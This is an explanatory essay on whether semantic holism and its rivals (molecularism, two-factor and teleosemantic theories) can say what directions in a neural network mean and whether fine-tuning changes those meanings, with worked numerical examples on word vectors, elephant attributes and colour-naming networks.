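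But Block, who is sympathetic to holism, thinks the step from "there is no principled line" to "everything counts" is a fallacy. There is no principled line between bald men and men with hair, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. He also points out that the attack on analytic truths can count against holism. If any inference that helps fix a meaning must be analytic, and nothing is analytic, then no inferences fix meanings, and holism is false too. Holists can avoid this by denying that such inferences have to be analytic, but molecularists can then say the same. So the second premise is the weak point of the argument. It gives molecularists a reason to say which inferences count and why, but it does not show that they can't.

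If one accepts both premises, a change in the meaning of one word spreads to many others. "Squirrel" is inferentially connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". If "Australia" came to mean something else, the inferences from "koala" would change, and so would the meanings of "koala", "animal" and "squirrel" in turn. People also infer from "that is a squirrel" that it is not a building or a number, so "squirrel" is directly connected to almost every other noun.

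### Why neural networks look like friendly ground

A theory of this kind applies naturally to computers, since a program manipulates symbols by their relations to other symbols. Rapaport defends the holistic version in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*. He argues that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions, and that a computer could therefore understand language through the relations among its symbols alone.

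Paul Churchland brought holism closer to neural networks by treating the activity of a group of neurons as a point in an activation space and identifying the content of a state with its position there. Fodor and Ernest Lepore disputed whether one could compare such positions between different brains. In an artificial network, researchers can at least measure every position exactly.

Language models seem to give holists even more support because of how they acquire their representations of words. The distributional hypothesis, which dates from the 1950s, is that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, illustrate it with a toy table of how often three words occur near three others:

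| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two rows measures how similar they are. It is 1 if the rows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Now suppose people started writing about birds that bark, and the count for "bird" and "bark" rose from 10 to 70. The cosine for "dog" and "bird" would rise to about 0.71, making "bird" the nearest neighbour of "dog" instead of "cat". If a word's meaning is its position relative to other words, the meaning of "dog" would have changed even though the numbers in its row stayed the same.

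Newer systems learn their vectors by prediction. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, trains a small network to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word, and uses the trained weights as the word's vector. Transformers also adjust each word's vector to the sentence it is in, but Grindrod and colleagues argue that these models are still fundamentally distributional. This adjustment should not count as evidence for holism, because "bank" may have one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan" even if neither meaning depends on what other words mean.

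Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a single word2vec vector has no significance outside its model. His evidence is that the vectors differ each time the model is trained, because training starts from random numbers. This shows that the coordinates themselves carry no meaning, but localists never claimed that they did. Different representations in two models could still have the same content because the same things activate them. Musil also suggests that the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours did better on tests of meaning because its training follows holist principles. But the two versions also differ in more mundane ways. Grindrod and colleagues report that one tends to suit small collections of text and rare words, and the other large collections and common words.

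A more basic objection to the distributional view as a theory of meaning is that a word's meaning may explain its distribution. "Dog" probably occurs near "paws" because people use "dog" to talk about dogs, and dogs have paws. On this account, a model that learns from distributions infers meaning from its effects. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but set it aside. A model trained only on text has no evidence except relations among words, but its directions could still stand for either positions in a pattern of words or the things that produced the pattern.

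### What holism predicts about a changed network

For a holist, the direction in the medical example changed its meaning when the later layers began to use it differently, and so did every other direction connected to it, even indirectly. If fine-tuning taught a model one new fact about koalas, the meanings of its directions for "animal" and "squirrel" would also change slightly, even if those directions responded to every available text as before.

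Under holism, a network's weights can change without any meanings changing. For example, rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every component to match preserves all the relations among the directions, so holists and localists agree that no meaning changes.

A holist can also hold that a representation has kept its meaning when a localist would say the meaning has changed. Suppose an engineer swaps the input codes for the tokens "cat" and "dog" and leaves the rest of the network alone. A localist would probably say that the old "cat" direction now stands for dogs. Whether a holist agrees depends on what counts as part of a role. Block's conceptual roles include only what happens inside the body. If the roles in a network likewise begin just after the input codes, the swap leaves them all intact and the direction still means "cat". Harman's roles also include connections to the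 world. In his view, something is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red things. By that standard, the swap has changed the role of the "cat" direction, and therefore its meaning.

Holism alone does not predict how much each meaning will change. A holist who wants to say that "koala" changes more than "teapot" needs a measure of similarity between meanings.

### Pet fish

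The usual explanation for how people understand new sentences is that meaning is compositional, so the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Fodor and Lepore argued that inferential roles do not work this way. From "it is a pet fish" one can usually infer that it weighs less than three ounces. That does not follow from "it is a pet", since dogs are pets, or from "it is a fish", since tuna are fish, or from combining the inferences that each supports. So if meanings are compositional, they argued, meanings are not inferential roles.

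Block replied that the objection leaves some inferences out. If all of a word's inferences belong to its meaning, then the meaning of "pet" includes the inference to "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish". Combined with "fish", this gives the inference from "pet fish" to "weighs less than three ounces". One can exclude the conditional inference only by assuming that some inferences do not contribute to meaning, which the holist denies. Block calls this hyper-compositionality, because each word's meaning contains information about all the others. He defines the meaning of a sentence as a pair of sets, the inferences to it and the inferences from it, and the meaning of a word as the collection of these pairs for every sentence that contains it.

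This answers the argument as stated, but only by putting the meaning of every sentence into each of its words. To learn the meaning of "pet" in this form, someone would already need to know about pet fish. Block concedes that his recipe does not explain how people build up meanings from parts, or why anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. He leaves those explanations to psychology. Brandom concedes more, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. He agrees that the meanings of a phrase's parts do not settle its meaning by themselves, but holds that the meanings of all expressions at one level of complexity together settle those at the next. He thinks this is enough to explain how people learn a language and understand new sentences.

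Both replies could apply to a single network, and Block's has a simple mechanical counterpart. Suppose that an input activates a "pet" direction with strength $p$ and a "fish" direction with strength $f$, and that a neuron in the next layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + f - 1.5)$$

If each strength is either 0 or 1, the neuron gives 0 for a pet that is not a fish, 0 for a fish that is not a pet and 0.5 for a pet fish. Its output can then promote "weighs little". The vector for "pet fish" is the sum of its parts, yet it leads to an inference that neither part leads to alone. A holist would say that this neuron contributes to the meaning of "pet", while a localist would say that it stores a fact about pet fish. Both descriptions fit the mechanism, so compositionality does not seem to give a strong reason to prefer either view of networks.

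### Changing one's mind

The instability objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone believes that the sculptor Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects this. The change alters what they would infer from the sentence, so for a holist it also alters what the sentence means. They have therefore not rejected their former belief, because the sentence that expressed it now means something else. In Block's version, you cannot really change your mind about anything. Reasoning to a new conclusion also becomes difficult, since accepting the conclusion would change the meanings of the words in the premises.

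A trained network avoids part of this problem because its weights stay fixed while it runs, whereas a person's beliefs change all day. If a direction's role consists in how the network would respond to every possible input, that role stays the same throughout a conversation. The objection applies to a network only when someone changes its weights, as in fine-tuning, which produces the same odd result. If a developer trains a model to call a drug unsafe after it had called the drug safe, then on the holist view the new answer does not contradict the old one, because the representations behind the two answers differ in meaning.

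Some holists accept this consequence. Quine, Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam rejected the assumption that changing one's beliefs is clearly different from changing what one means. Most who take this view add that the old and new meanings are similar enough to explain why people seem to change their minds. Someone who studies a single network could give the same reply, but then the claim "fine-tuning changed what this direction means" would be uninformative, because it would almost always be true.

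David Lewis suggested a less drastic reply, in which a state only has to fit most of a role. If three inferences are central to "if", a symbol could mean "if" as long as it supports any two of them. Someone could then give up one of the inferences without changing what they mean by "if". This would work well for a network, because researchers could check how much of a direction's earlier role had survived. But under Lewis's rule, more than one symbol might fit. The rule also weakens holism considerably, since many changes in a role would no longer change the meaning.

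### Disagreement and the community

The same reasoning makes disagreement between people look impossible. Block imagines that he infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and you do not. You and he then mean different things by "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", so the sentence he accepts differs in meaning from the one you reject. Agreement is almost as hard, because two people who both accept the sentence will differ over something else, and so will also mean different things by it.

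One answer, a version of which Brandom defends, is that the inferences of a whole community fix the meanings of its words. Two people can then disagree about rattling snakes in the same language, because their individual inferences don't settle what the words mean. Defenders of this view have to say whose inferences count, such as those of the majority or of experts. Experts change their minds about something every day, and in a holistic language each change would affect the meaning of every word. So the view explains disagreement between people alive today better than disagreement with someone who lived a century ago.

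This reply does not help with directions in a single network. A model's written words belong to a public language, and one could say that "dog" in its output means what English speakers mean by it. But no community uses the model's internal directions. Each direction could inherit its meaning from the public word it is associated with, but this would abandon holism about the network, because fine-tuning could then change a direction's meaning only by associating it with a different word, and the rest of its role would not matter.

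### The inferences one ought to make

Holism also makes it hard to explain how anyone could be wrong. If all of a person's inferences help to fix what they mean by "whale", including the inference that whales are fish, then perhaps the word, as they use it, refers to something that really is a fish. This is the same problem as with foxes at dusk, applied to inferences. Considering more of the person's inferences doesn't solve it, because the mistaken ones are included.

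Brandom offers a remedy for both this problem and instability. He ties meaning to the inferences people ought to make, whether or not they make them. What people should infer about the atomic number of gold has always been the same, even though they have believed different things about it. The remedy is not perfect. If the price of gold rose above that of platinum, people should stop inferring that gold is cheaper, yet a change of price surely does not change what "gold" means.

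It is hard to say what a direction in a network ought to do. The training objective supplies one standard, because some connections would predict the training text better than others. But Musil imagines text full of sentences such as "Cats can fly", and by that standard a model trained on it ought to connect "cat" with flying. Fine-tuning also usually changes the objective, so the standard would change just when we need it to stay the same. Another possible standard is truth, by which the "cat" direction ought to support only true conclusions about cats. But to apply that standard, we must already know that the direction stands for cats, which the theory was meant to explain. Human speakers correct one another, and that practice might supply the standard, but a network's components have nothing like it.

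Holists such as Block also cannot use Brandom's two replies, because they aim to explain an individual's psychology by what is inside that individual. Most researchers who study networks are in a similar position, since they want a direction's meaning to help explain what a particular model does.

### Laws about contents that nobody shares

Finally, Fodor and Lepore argue that holism rules out psychological laws. For example, it seems to be a law that believing one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenalin. If no two people ever have exactly the same belief, there is no single belief that one is in danger, and the law applies to nobody. The corresponding worry about networks is that no claim about what a "refusal" direction does could apply both before and after fine-tuning.

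Block answers that laws do not need to mention particular contents. They can have the form "for any action and any goal, if someone wants the goal and believes the action is required for it, they will try to do it". Such a law can be true even if no two people have the same goal. He adds that physics has no laws about slippery rocks on mountain tops either, although such rocks damage cars on the roads below. He compares holistic mental states to the total state of a computer, including every memory cell. The same total state rarely recurs, yet exact laws govern how one state leads to the next.

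The equations of a neural network's layers are literally laws of this kind. They hold exactly both before and after fine-tuning, although the weights differ. But few people would be satisfied with an explanation of a refusal that consisted of billions of multiplications. A holist can still accept that the same direction produces refusals in both versions of a model, as long as this finding is only about a vehicle and its effects on the output. But the holist cannot say that the direction means the same thing in both.

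## Intermediate views: meaning depends on some of the network, or only in part on the rest

Holists often argue by elimination that localism can't explain error and molecularism can't separate the inferences that matter to meaning from those that don't, so holism seems to be the only view left. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument shows, at most, that the determinants of meaning are connected. Holism also requires every change in them to change the meaning.

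### Changing every weight but no meaning

Consider an invented neuron that detects squares. Its input $r$ is 1 if a shape has four right angles and 0 otherwise, and its input $s$ is 1 if all the sides are equal and 0 otherwise. It fires when

$$1.0\,r + 0.8\,s - 1.2 > 0$$

The left-hand side is 0.6 for a square, −0.2 for an oblong and −0.4 for a rhombus without right angles, so the neuron fires only for squares. Now suppose fine-tuning changes all three numbers:

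$$0.9\,r + 0.9\,s - 1.1 > 0$$

A square now gives 0.7, and the other two shapes give −0.2. The neuron still fires only for squares, as it would with any threshold larger than either weight and smaller than their sum.

If the neuron's meaning depends only on which shapes activate it, its weights can vary within some range without changing that meaning, but even a small step outside the range changes it. So although the weights determine what neurons mean, fine-tuning a large network could shift every weight and change the meanings of only the few neurons whose weights left their ranges.

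Some theories allow no such range. Under Field's definition, two sentences have the same role only if a whole set of probabilities matches exactly, and a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 would probably alter some probability later in the network. But someone who adopts that definition is arguing for holism from a claim about what meaning is, and the failure of other views adds little to that argument. Exact matching is also hard to justify for networks, because developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and by this standard the rounding would change nearly every meaning in the model.

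### Drawing a line around a few inferences

Molecularists hold that only a few inferences fix a word's meaning, so on their view someone who is wrong about most facts about tigers can still mean tigers by "tiger". Fodor and Lepore objected that this position is unstable, because separating those few inferences from the rest seems to require the analytic–synthetic distinction that Quine attacked.

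Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains that the chosen inferences must also meet two demands that are hard to meet together. It must be plausible that most people who have the concept make these inferences, and the inferences must be detailed enough to distinguish that concept from others. Nearly everyone infers "animal" from "tiger", but that inference does not distinguish tigers from lions. "Native only to Asia" does, but many people who know what tigers are have never learned it. Shea thinks attempts to find a suitable set have had little success, except perhaps for logical words.

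Even so, philosophers have become more optimistic about drawing the line. Paul Boghossian argued that some statements are analytic in the sense that understanding them is enough to justify believing them. Paul Horwich proposed that a word's meaning comes from the basic pattern of use that explains the rest of its use. Critics such as Timothy Williamson reply that a competent speaker can coherently doubt almost any inference proposed as part of a word's meaning. For example, a logician might reject a textbook rule for "if" on theoretical grounds and still understand the word.

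Horwich's proposal would be fairly easy to try on a network. Suppose a "tiger" direction strengthens an "animal" direction, which then produces most of the effects that "tiger" has on the output. Cutting that connection would change the output a great deal, while cutting the connection from "tiger" to a direction for one particular novel would change almost nothing. Researchers could rank connections by the size of these changes without deciding which truths are analytic, though they would still have to choose a cut-off.

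Even a few inferences can form chains, so a change in the meaning of "alive" could change the meaning of "animal" and then "tiger", much as changes spread under holism. The effects of a change stay small only if the chains are short and end in representations that get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from what causes them.

### Two kinds of content

Another way to limit holism is to apply it to only one part of meaning. Block and Field both defended a two-factor view, on which a word has a wide content (what it refers to) and a narrow content (its role in a person's thinking). Only the narrow content is holistic. Suppose a model calls a drug safe and, after fine-tuning, calls it unsafe. The narrow contents behind its answers have changed, but the wide contents still concern the same drug and property, so the new answer contradicts the old one, which a simple holist could not say.

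In the medical example, the two-factor view implies that the direction keeps its wide content, because the same questions activate it, but that its narrow content changes, because the later layers now respond differently. That seems a sensible description, but some philosophers doubt that narrow content is really content, since it cannot be true or false. Block agrees that it cannot, and uses this to defend holism. If narrow contents have no truth conditions, all of a person's beliefs can help to fix them without this making the beliefs true.

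It is also unclear what holds the two contents together. Fodor and Lepore asked why something could not have the narrow content of "water" and refer to the number four. An engineer could build something close to this by rewiring a language model so that the number four activated the direction that water used to activate, while leaving the later layers unchanged. A question about four chairs might then produce an answer about rivers. Further training would correct this because the model's predictions would be poor. Training therefore keeps the two contents aligned in practice, but only where the training data would expose a mismatch. This does not show that they have to go together.

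David Chalmers has a more recent theory that connects them more closely. It draws on Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In Chalmers's theory, the word "water" has the same primary intension for a person on Earth and their exact duplicate on Twin Earth. A primary intension is roughly a rule that gives the word's reference for each way the speaker's surroundings might turn out to be. This rule picks out water on Earth and the other liquid on Twin Earth, and it can't pick out something unrelated, such as the number four. But the word's inferential role only helps to determine the rule, so the role might change while the rule stays the same. The theory therefore allows the determinants of meaning to be holistic without implying that meanings are.

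### What matters in a particular context

Akeel Bilgrami distinguishes between a word's aggregate content, which depends on all of a person's beliefs, and its local content, which depends only on those that matter in the situation. If someone offers you sugar with your coffee, only your beliefs about its taste, colour and texture are likely to affect your answer, even if you also know about its chemistry or the history of the sugar trade. Two people can share the local content of "sugar" in this situation even though their other beliefs about it are very different. Bilgrami thinks communication and psychological explanation involve only local content. His view resembles molecularism within each conversation, but the beliefs that count vary from one conversation to the next.

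This approach suits networks quite well, because only a small fraction of a model's directions is active on any one input. The local content of a "sugar" direction would depend on how it interacts with the other active directions. Fine-tuning a model on the history of the sugar trade could then change what the direction means in conversations about history but not in those about coffee.

Disagreement is a problem for Bilgrami's view. When two versions of a model disagree about whether a drug is safe, the disputed belief is obviously relevant, so their local contents differ when they need to be the same. Bilgrami could limit local content to what both sides accept, but that would make it less useful for explaining behaviour, because the disputed belief affects what each side does. Shared mistakes are also a problem. Suppose two people believe that all sugar comes from sugar cane, and one asks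 the other to name a product that comes from a single kind of plant. If that belief helps to fix what they mean by "sugar", then "sugar" has to be a correct answer, even though people also make sugar from beet.

### Writers and readers

Some monkeys run into trees when they hear another monkey's leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. *Teleosemantics* uses these calls to explain Ruth Millikan's 1984 distinction between the producer of a signal, here the monkey that calls, and its consumers, the monkeys that respond. The consumers' response determines what a call means, because the call is true when that response would help them survive. Shea describes how Millikan applies this to honeybees. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights helped earlier colonies survive because they led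 to nectar, so the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in that direction.

Other philosophers give more weight to the producer. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Karen Neander's theory as the most developed version of this approach. In her view, a representation's content depends on what causes it when the producer is working as it should. For example, small, dark, moving objects such as flies cause a state in a frog's visual system that makes it snap at them, and snapping has been useful because such objects were usually food. The state represents something small, dark and moving if the producer fixes its content, but food if the consumer does.

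In a network, the components that write a vector into the residual stream correspond to producers, those that read it correspond to consumers, and training takes the place of natural selection. A theory based on writers and readers is an intermediate view because a representation's meaning depends on the components directly connected to it, not on the meanings of all the other representations.

On such a theory, the direction in the medical example keeps its meaning even though its readers changed, because its meaning depends on when the readers' response succeeds. Advice to see a doctor is appropriate when a question is about medicine, just as a detailed answer was before. Similarly, if monkeys began to hide in burrows when they heard the leopard alarm, the alarm would still be about leopards. The direction's content would change if the new response suited different circumstances. For example,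 if the developer had trained the later layers to refuse, and refusals were appropriate only for dangerous questions, the direction might come to stand for danger.

Shea thinks this kind of theory works well for animal signals but is difficult to apply to brains, where distinct consumers are hard to find. If each layer of processing is treated as the consumer of the layer below, a consumer's output consists of more representations, and it is unclear whether anyone could say when these were successful without already knowing what they meant. Brain connections also skip layers and run in several directions. For instance, information about colour affects how the brain perceives the movement of surfaces both directly and through another area that calculates local motion. Treating everything that arrives as a single message about where an object is moving obscures what colour contributed. A transformer's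 residual stream raises the same difficulty, because every later layer can read it.

Shea therefore does not let consumers determine content. He starts with the tasks that a system performs reliably because natural selection or learning has stabilised how it performs them. He then asks which relations between the system's internal states and the world explain its success. Often the relation is a correlation, and the state represents the thing whose correlation with it explains the success.

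This implies that fine-tuning can change a direction's content without changing what activates it. Suppose a direction is active on medical questions, and most people who ask them are worried. While training rewards accurate medical answers, the direction's correlation with medicine explains the model's success. If fine-tuning rewards reassuring answers instead, the direction's correlation with worry might explain that success better. On Shea's theory, then, content depends on what the whole system does, but it doesn't follow that changing one representation's content changes the content of all the others.

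### One elephant or two

Different circuits, which are groups of components that do a job together, may also use different information from the same vector. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical language model that represents a thousand animals in only fifty dimensions. Each dimension stands for an attribute, such as size or furriness, and each animal's direction is a combination of attributes. Some circuits read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attributes, and one of these might infer that a furry animal will cause problems for people with allergies. A circuit that reads size might also deal with houses and economies.

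Bushnaq aimed to show that the directions a model uses need not form the kind of dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. The animal directions add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute directions, so adding both sets at full strength would give twice the activation vector.

The commenter chanind objected that this model has no real elephant direction, only a set of attributes that often occur together. If an elephant and a rabbit were both tiny, furry and pink, the model would have no way to distinguish them. Bushnaq replied that the elephant direction is almost at right angles to each attribute, so a circuit can read it with interference of only about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. The model could therefore represent "elephant" and "tiny" together without much confusion.

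Adam Newgas agreed with chanind and asked what would happen if fine-tuning taught the model which animals' names score well in Scrabble. A simplified version, with invented numbers, has three original attributes (grey, big and mammal) and a new one (high-scoring). An old circuit stores the popular belief that elephants are afraid of mice. It adds up the three original attributes and fires if the total is above 2.5. A new circuit, formed during fine-tuning, adds up all four and fires above 3.5. "Elephant" is worth 13 points in Scrabble and "rhino" 8, so the model gives the new attribute only to elephants.

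| Text is about | Vector | Old circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| an elephant, before fine-tuning | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3, fires | does not exist yet |
| an elephant, after fine-tuning | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3, fires | 4, fires |
| a rhino, after fine-tuning | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3, fires | 3, does not fire |

The old circuit still checks for "grey, big, mammal", because the new training data contained nothing about what animals fear. An interpretability tool that had labelled this combination "elephant" would now have to account for two combinations. Newgas argued that a model with a separate elephant direction, independent of any facts about elephants, would avoid this problem because both circuits would read that same direction.

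Bushnaq answered that a good tool should show two related but different directions. He added that the same thing could happen in an ordinary model if fine-tuning turned the elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with newly learned features. New circuits would then read the new direction, while old ones would read the old direction. In Newgas's case the difference between the two directions represents a Scrabble score, but Bushnaq did not see why that should matter if the tool could measure its size.

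Its size depends on the number of attributes. With three original attributes, the cosine between the old and new elephant directions is 0.87. With fifty equally strong ones, adding another would give a cosine of 0.99, and rhinos would probably differ from elephants in enough other ways for both circuits to distinguish them. The number of attributes also matters when the model reads about a pink elephant. With three attributes, the old circuit's total falls from 3 to 2, so it does not fire and the model fails to recall that elephants are afraid of mice. With fifty, the total falls only from 50 to 49. Newgas's objection is therefore convincing when a model identifies elephants by a handful of attributes, but much less so when it uses fifty.

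Whether the fine-tuned model has one elephant concept also depends on what we count. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, recommends being explicit about which things in a network have content. The model writes one vector for elephants, but its circuits read two directions. A theory that bases content on the circuits that read a direction can give both directions the same content, because both circuits do their jobs properly when the text is about an elephant. The old circuit's firing for rhinos is then an error. A two-factor theorist would give the directions the same wide content but different narrow content. A strict holist would say that the model now has two concepts, both different from the original.

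### When a representation has many readers

The elephant vector has at least two readers, but some vectors probably have far more. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2026, looks for representations that are available to large parts of a model at once. The researchers began by measuring how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts:

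$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token where the change happens, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. They used $J_\ell$ to calculate one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the "elephant" direction, for example, makes the model more likely to say "elephant", immediately or later in the text.

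In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified these directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but it amplified the output directions of individual neurons no more than random ones. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that were best at copying the token directions from one position to another. In another experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model about it. The model reported the concept 54% of the time normally, but only 9% with those heads switched off. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate.

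These results suggest that some representations are read by a very large number of components. The meaning of such a representation depends on more of the network but less on any single component, so it need not be unstable. If a hundred components use a direction as a sign of elephants and fine-tuning changes one of them, the other ninety-nine still use it that way. If only one component read the direction, the same change could replace its entire use. However, fine-tuning can also change many components at once.

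The method selects these directions for their effect on the output, so one would expect later layers to amplify them to some extent. It also tests each direction on its own, although an MLP's response normally depends on what else is present, and it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Typically about 25 of these directions were active at once, and they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of what the model represents therefore seems to lie elsewhere. Weak amplification leaves open the possibility that many meanings depend on only a small part of the network, but it does not prove that few components use a representation.

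## How to tell whether two representations mean the same

To find out whether changing one part of a network has altered the meanings of the rest, researchers need a standard for when a representation from before the change means the same as one from after it. A classifier's outputs are fairly easy to compare because, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out, they have clear meanings that every model shares. Internal representations don't come with labels, and two models may use different directions for dogs or have different numbers of neurons available to represent them.

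A localist can compare two representations by checking what activates each direction. A strict holist thinks that almost any change to the network alters every meaning, and so usually looks for similar meanings instead of identical ones.

### The appeal to similarity

The similarity reply to the instability objection is that people rarely mean exactly the same thing by a word but usually mean something close enough to understand one another. Two people may disagree about whether cats are affectionate but agree about most other things about cats, so they mean nearly the same thing by "cat". Likewise, a model's representation of "animal" would mean almost the same thing after the model learned one new fact about koalas.

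The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties with using shared beliefs to measure similarity of meaning. The first is that people may share very few beliefs about some things, as when one person grew up in Omaha and the other has never visited. The second is more basic. Two people may seem to share the belief that cats are mammals, but they do so only if they mean the same by "mammal", which the holist denies. Counting shared beliefs therefore presupposes the sameness of meaning that similarity was supposed to replace.

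A two-factor theorist can count beliefs as shared when they have the same wide content. This works, but it relies on a separate theory of what words refer to, which may well be localist. Considering only the beliefs that matter in a particular conversation would help with Omaha, since two people arranging a flight there need to agree on very little, but it would not help with "mammal".

An old worry about similarity, which goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is that any two things are similar in some respect. Grindrod and colleagues observe that a holist who does not say which respect matters would have to count every conversation as a success.

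### Along which dimensions?

Distance in Paul Churchland's activation spaces seems to provide a definite measure of similarity in meaning. Two states are similar in meaning if their points lie close together. Townsend (2023) writes in *Representation in Neural Networks* that in Churchland's early examples, each axis stood for a property, and a state's position along the axis showed how far the input had that property. For example, a colour could be a point in a space with one axis for each range of wavelengths.

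Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could tell whether two people had the same representational space. The axes would have to stand for the same properties, and deciding whether they did was, in their words, "the old semantic identity problem back again". Brains and networks also differ in size. If each neuron stands for a property, adding a neuron adds a property to everything the layer represents. In their example, "wet and potable" does not mean the same as "wet and potable and H₂O". Fodor and Lepore concluded that representations in layers of different sizes could never have the same meaning.

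Churchland gave up the meaningful axes in 1998. On his revised view, a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points in the space, and from its causal relations to "stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". He was therefore no longer relying on internal relations alone. He treated the average of the points that a category's members produce as the category's prototype. The distances between prototypes are supposed to reflect how alike the categories are.

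Grindrod and colleagues make a similar reply about word vectors. In their models, the axes have no meanings that would have to match. An axis of a count table might record how often each word occurs near "paws", which is a fact about the words' distribution, and the axes of a trained network lack even that interpretation. The number of axes still matters, since two words can be close in a space of $N$ dimensions and far apart in one of $N+1$. Grindrod and colleagues think experiments can settle the number. A circle drawn in three-dimensional space needs only two dimensions, while a space with too few dimensions loses some of the relations between words, a loss that tests of the model's performance can reveal.

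### Networks that learned to name colours

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell provided the measurement that Churchland's reply needed. In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998), they showed the same $m$ inputs to two networks and recorded the hidden-layer activations $x_1, \dots, x_m$ in one and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ in the other. They then calculated the distance between every pair of points within each network,

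$$d^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad d^Y_{ij} = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

and correlated the two lists of distances. The method never compares a coordinate in one network with a coordinate in the other, so the networks can have different numbers of neurons. It identifies each point by the input that produced it, which also avoids the circularity in counting shared beliefs. Nobody has to know what a point means to know that the 300th colour sample produced it.

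Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received 12 measurements of each sample's reflected light as decimals, while others received the same measurements as 96 binary digits or as a series of smooth bumps. A fourth group received only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. Laakso and Cottrell likened the four encodings to the sense organs of different species. They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden neurons but with different random starting weights.

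Correlations between networks with the same encoding were all above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for the three encodings based on light, and somewhat lower when one of the networks received list numbers. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. The rest had an average correlation of about 0.93 with networks of other sizes that used the same encoding. The distances between their hidden points had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the distances between inputs, so these networks had not simply copied their inputs.

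These results refute the claim that one cannot compare spaces of different sizes. They are weaker evidence that different "species" share meanings, because the decimal and smooth encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary one had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The list numbers were the only really different encoding, and in the second experiment networks that used them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used light. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

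All the networks also learned from the same five labels, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose two networks each gather their samples into five tight clusters at five corners of a cube, but which colours are neighbours in one network is unrelated to which are neighbours in the other. About a fifth of all pairs of samples share a colour, and the two samples in each of these pairs are close together in both networks, which is enough to produce an average correlation of roughly 0.8. The figure of 0.93 suggests that the networks also arranged the colours in somewhat similar ways, but a figure just above 0.8 may show little more than that both had learned to separate the colours.

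Fodor and Lepore also objected that nothing can be similar in content unless some things are identical in content. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, accepts the principle but denies that it harms the holist. Two networks would have identical contents if their distances matched perfectly, which would happen if they started with the same weights and trained on the same samples in the same order. This almost never happens in practice, but the theory still defines identical content.

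Shea thinks a network's content-bearing units are clusters of points, not individual neurons. Two layers of different sizes can form the same clusters, so adding a neuron does not have to add a property. He therefore regards matching distances as good evidence that two networks trained on the same task share contents, but not as a requirement. If two networks each had a cluster for red and a cluster for blue but placed them differently, Shea would say they still represent the same colours, whereas on Churchland's view their contents would differ.

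### Three animals in two dimensions

To see what these standards imply about a changed network, suppose that a layer of two neurons represents "dog", "cat" and "bird" with the vectors in the first column below. One engineer rotates all three vectors by 90 degrees. Another starts from the original vectors and moves only "bird".

| | Original | All rotated | Only "bird" moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
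| "cat" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| "bird" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| cosine of "dog" and "cat" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| cosine of "dog" and "bird" | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| cosine of "cat" and "bird" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

The rotation changes every coordinate but no cosine. Suppose a probe takes the first coordinate and answers "dog" if it is above 0.9. In the original network this works, because the coordinate is 1 for dogs, 0.8 for cats and 0 for birds. After the rotation, dogs give 0 and the probe misses them, although a new probe on the second coordinate would find them. (Grindrod and colleagues say that rotation also preserves city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis. That is true of a 90-degree turn but not in general. A 45-degree turn takes (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71) and raises its city-block distance from the origin from 1 to 1.41.)

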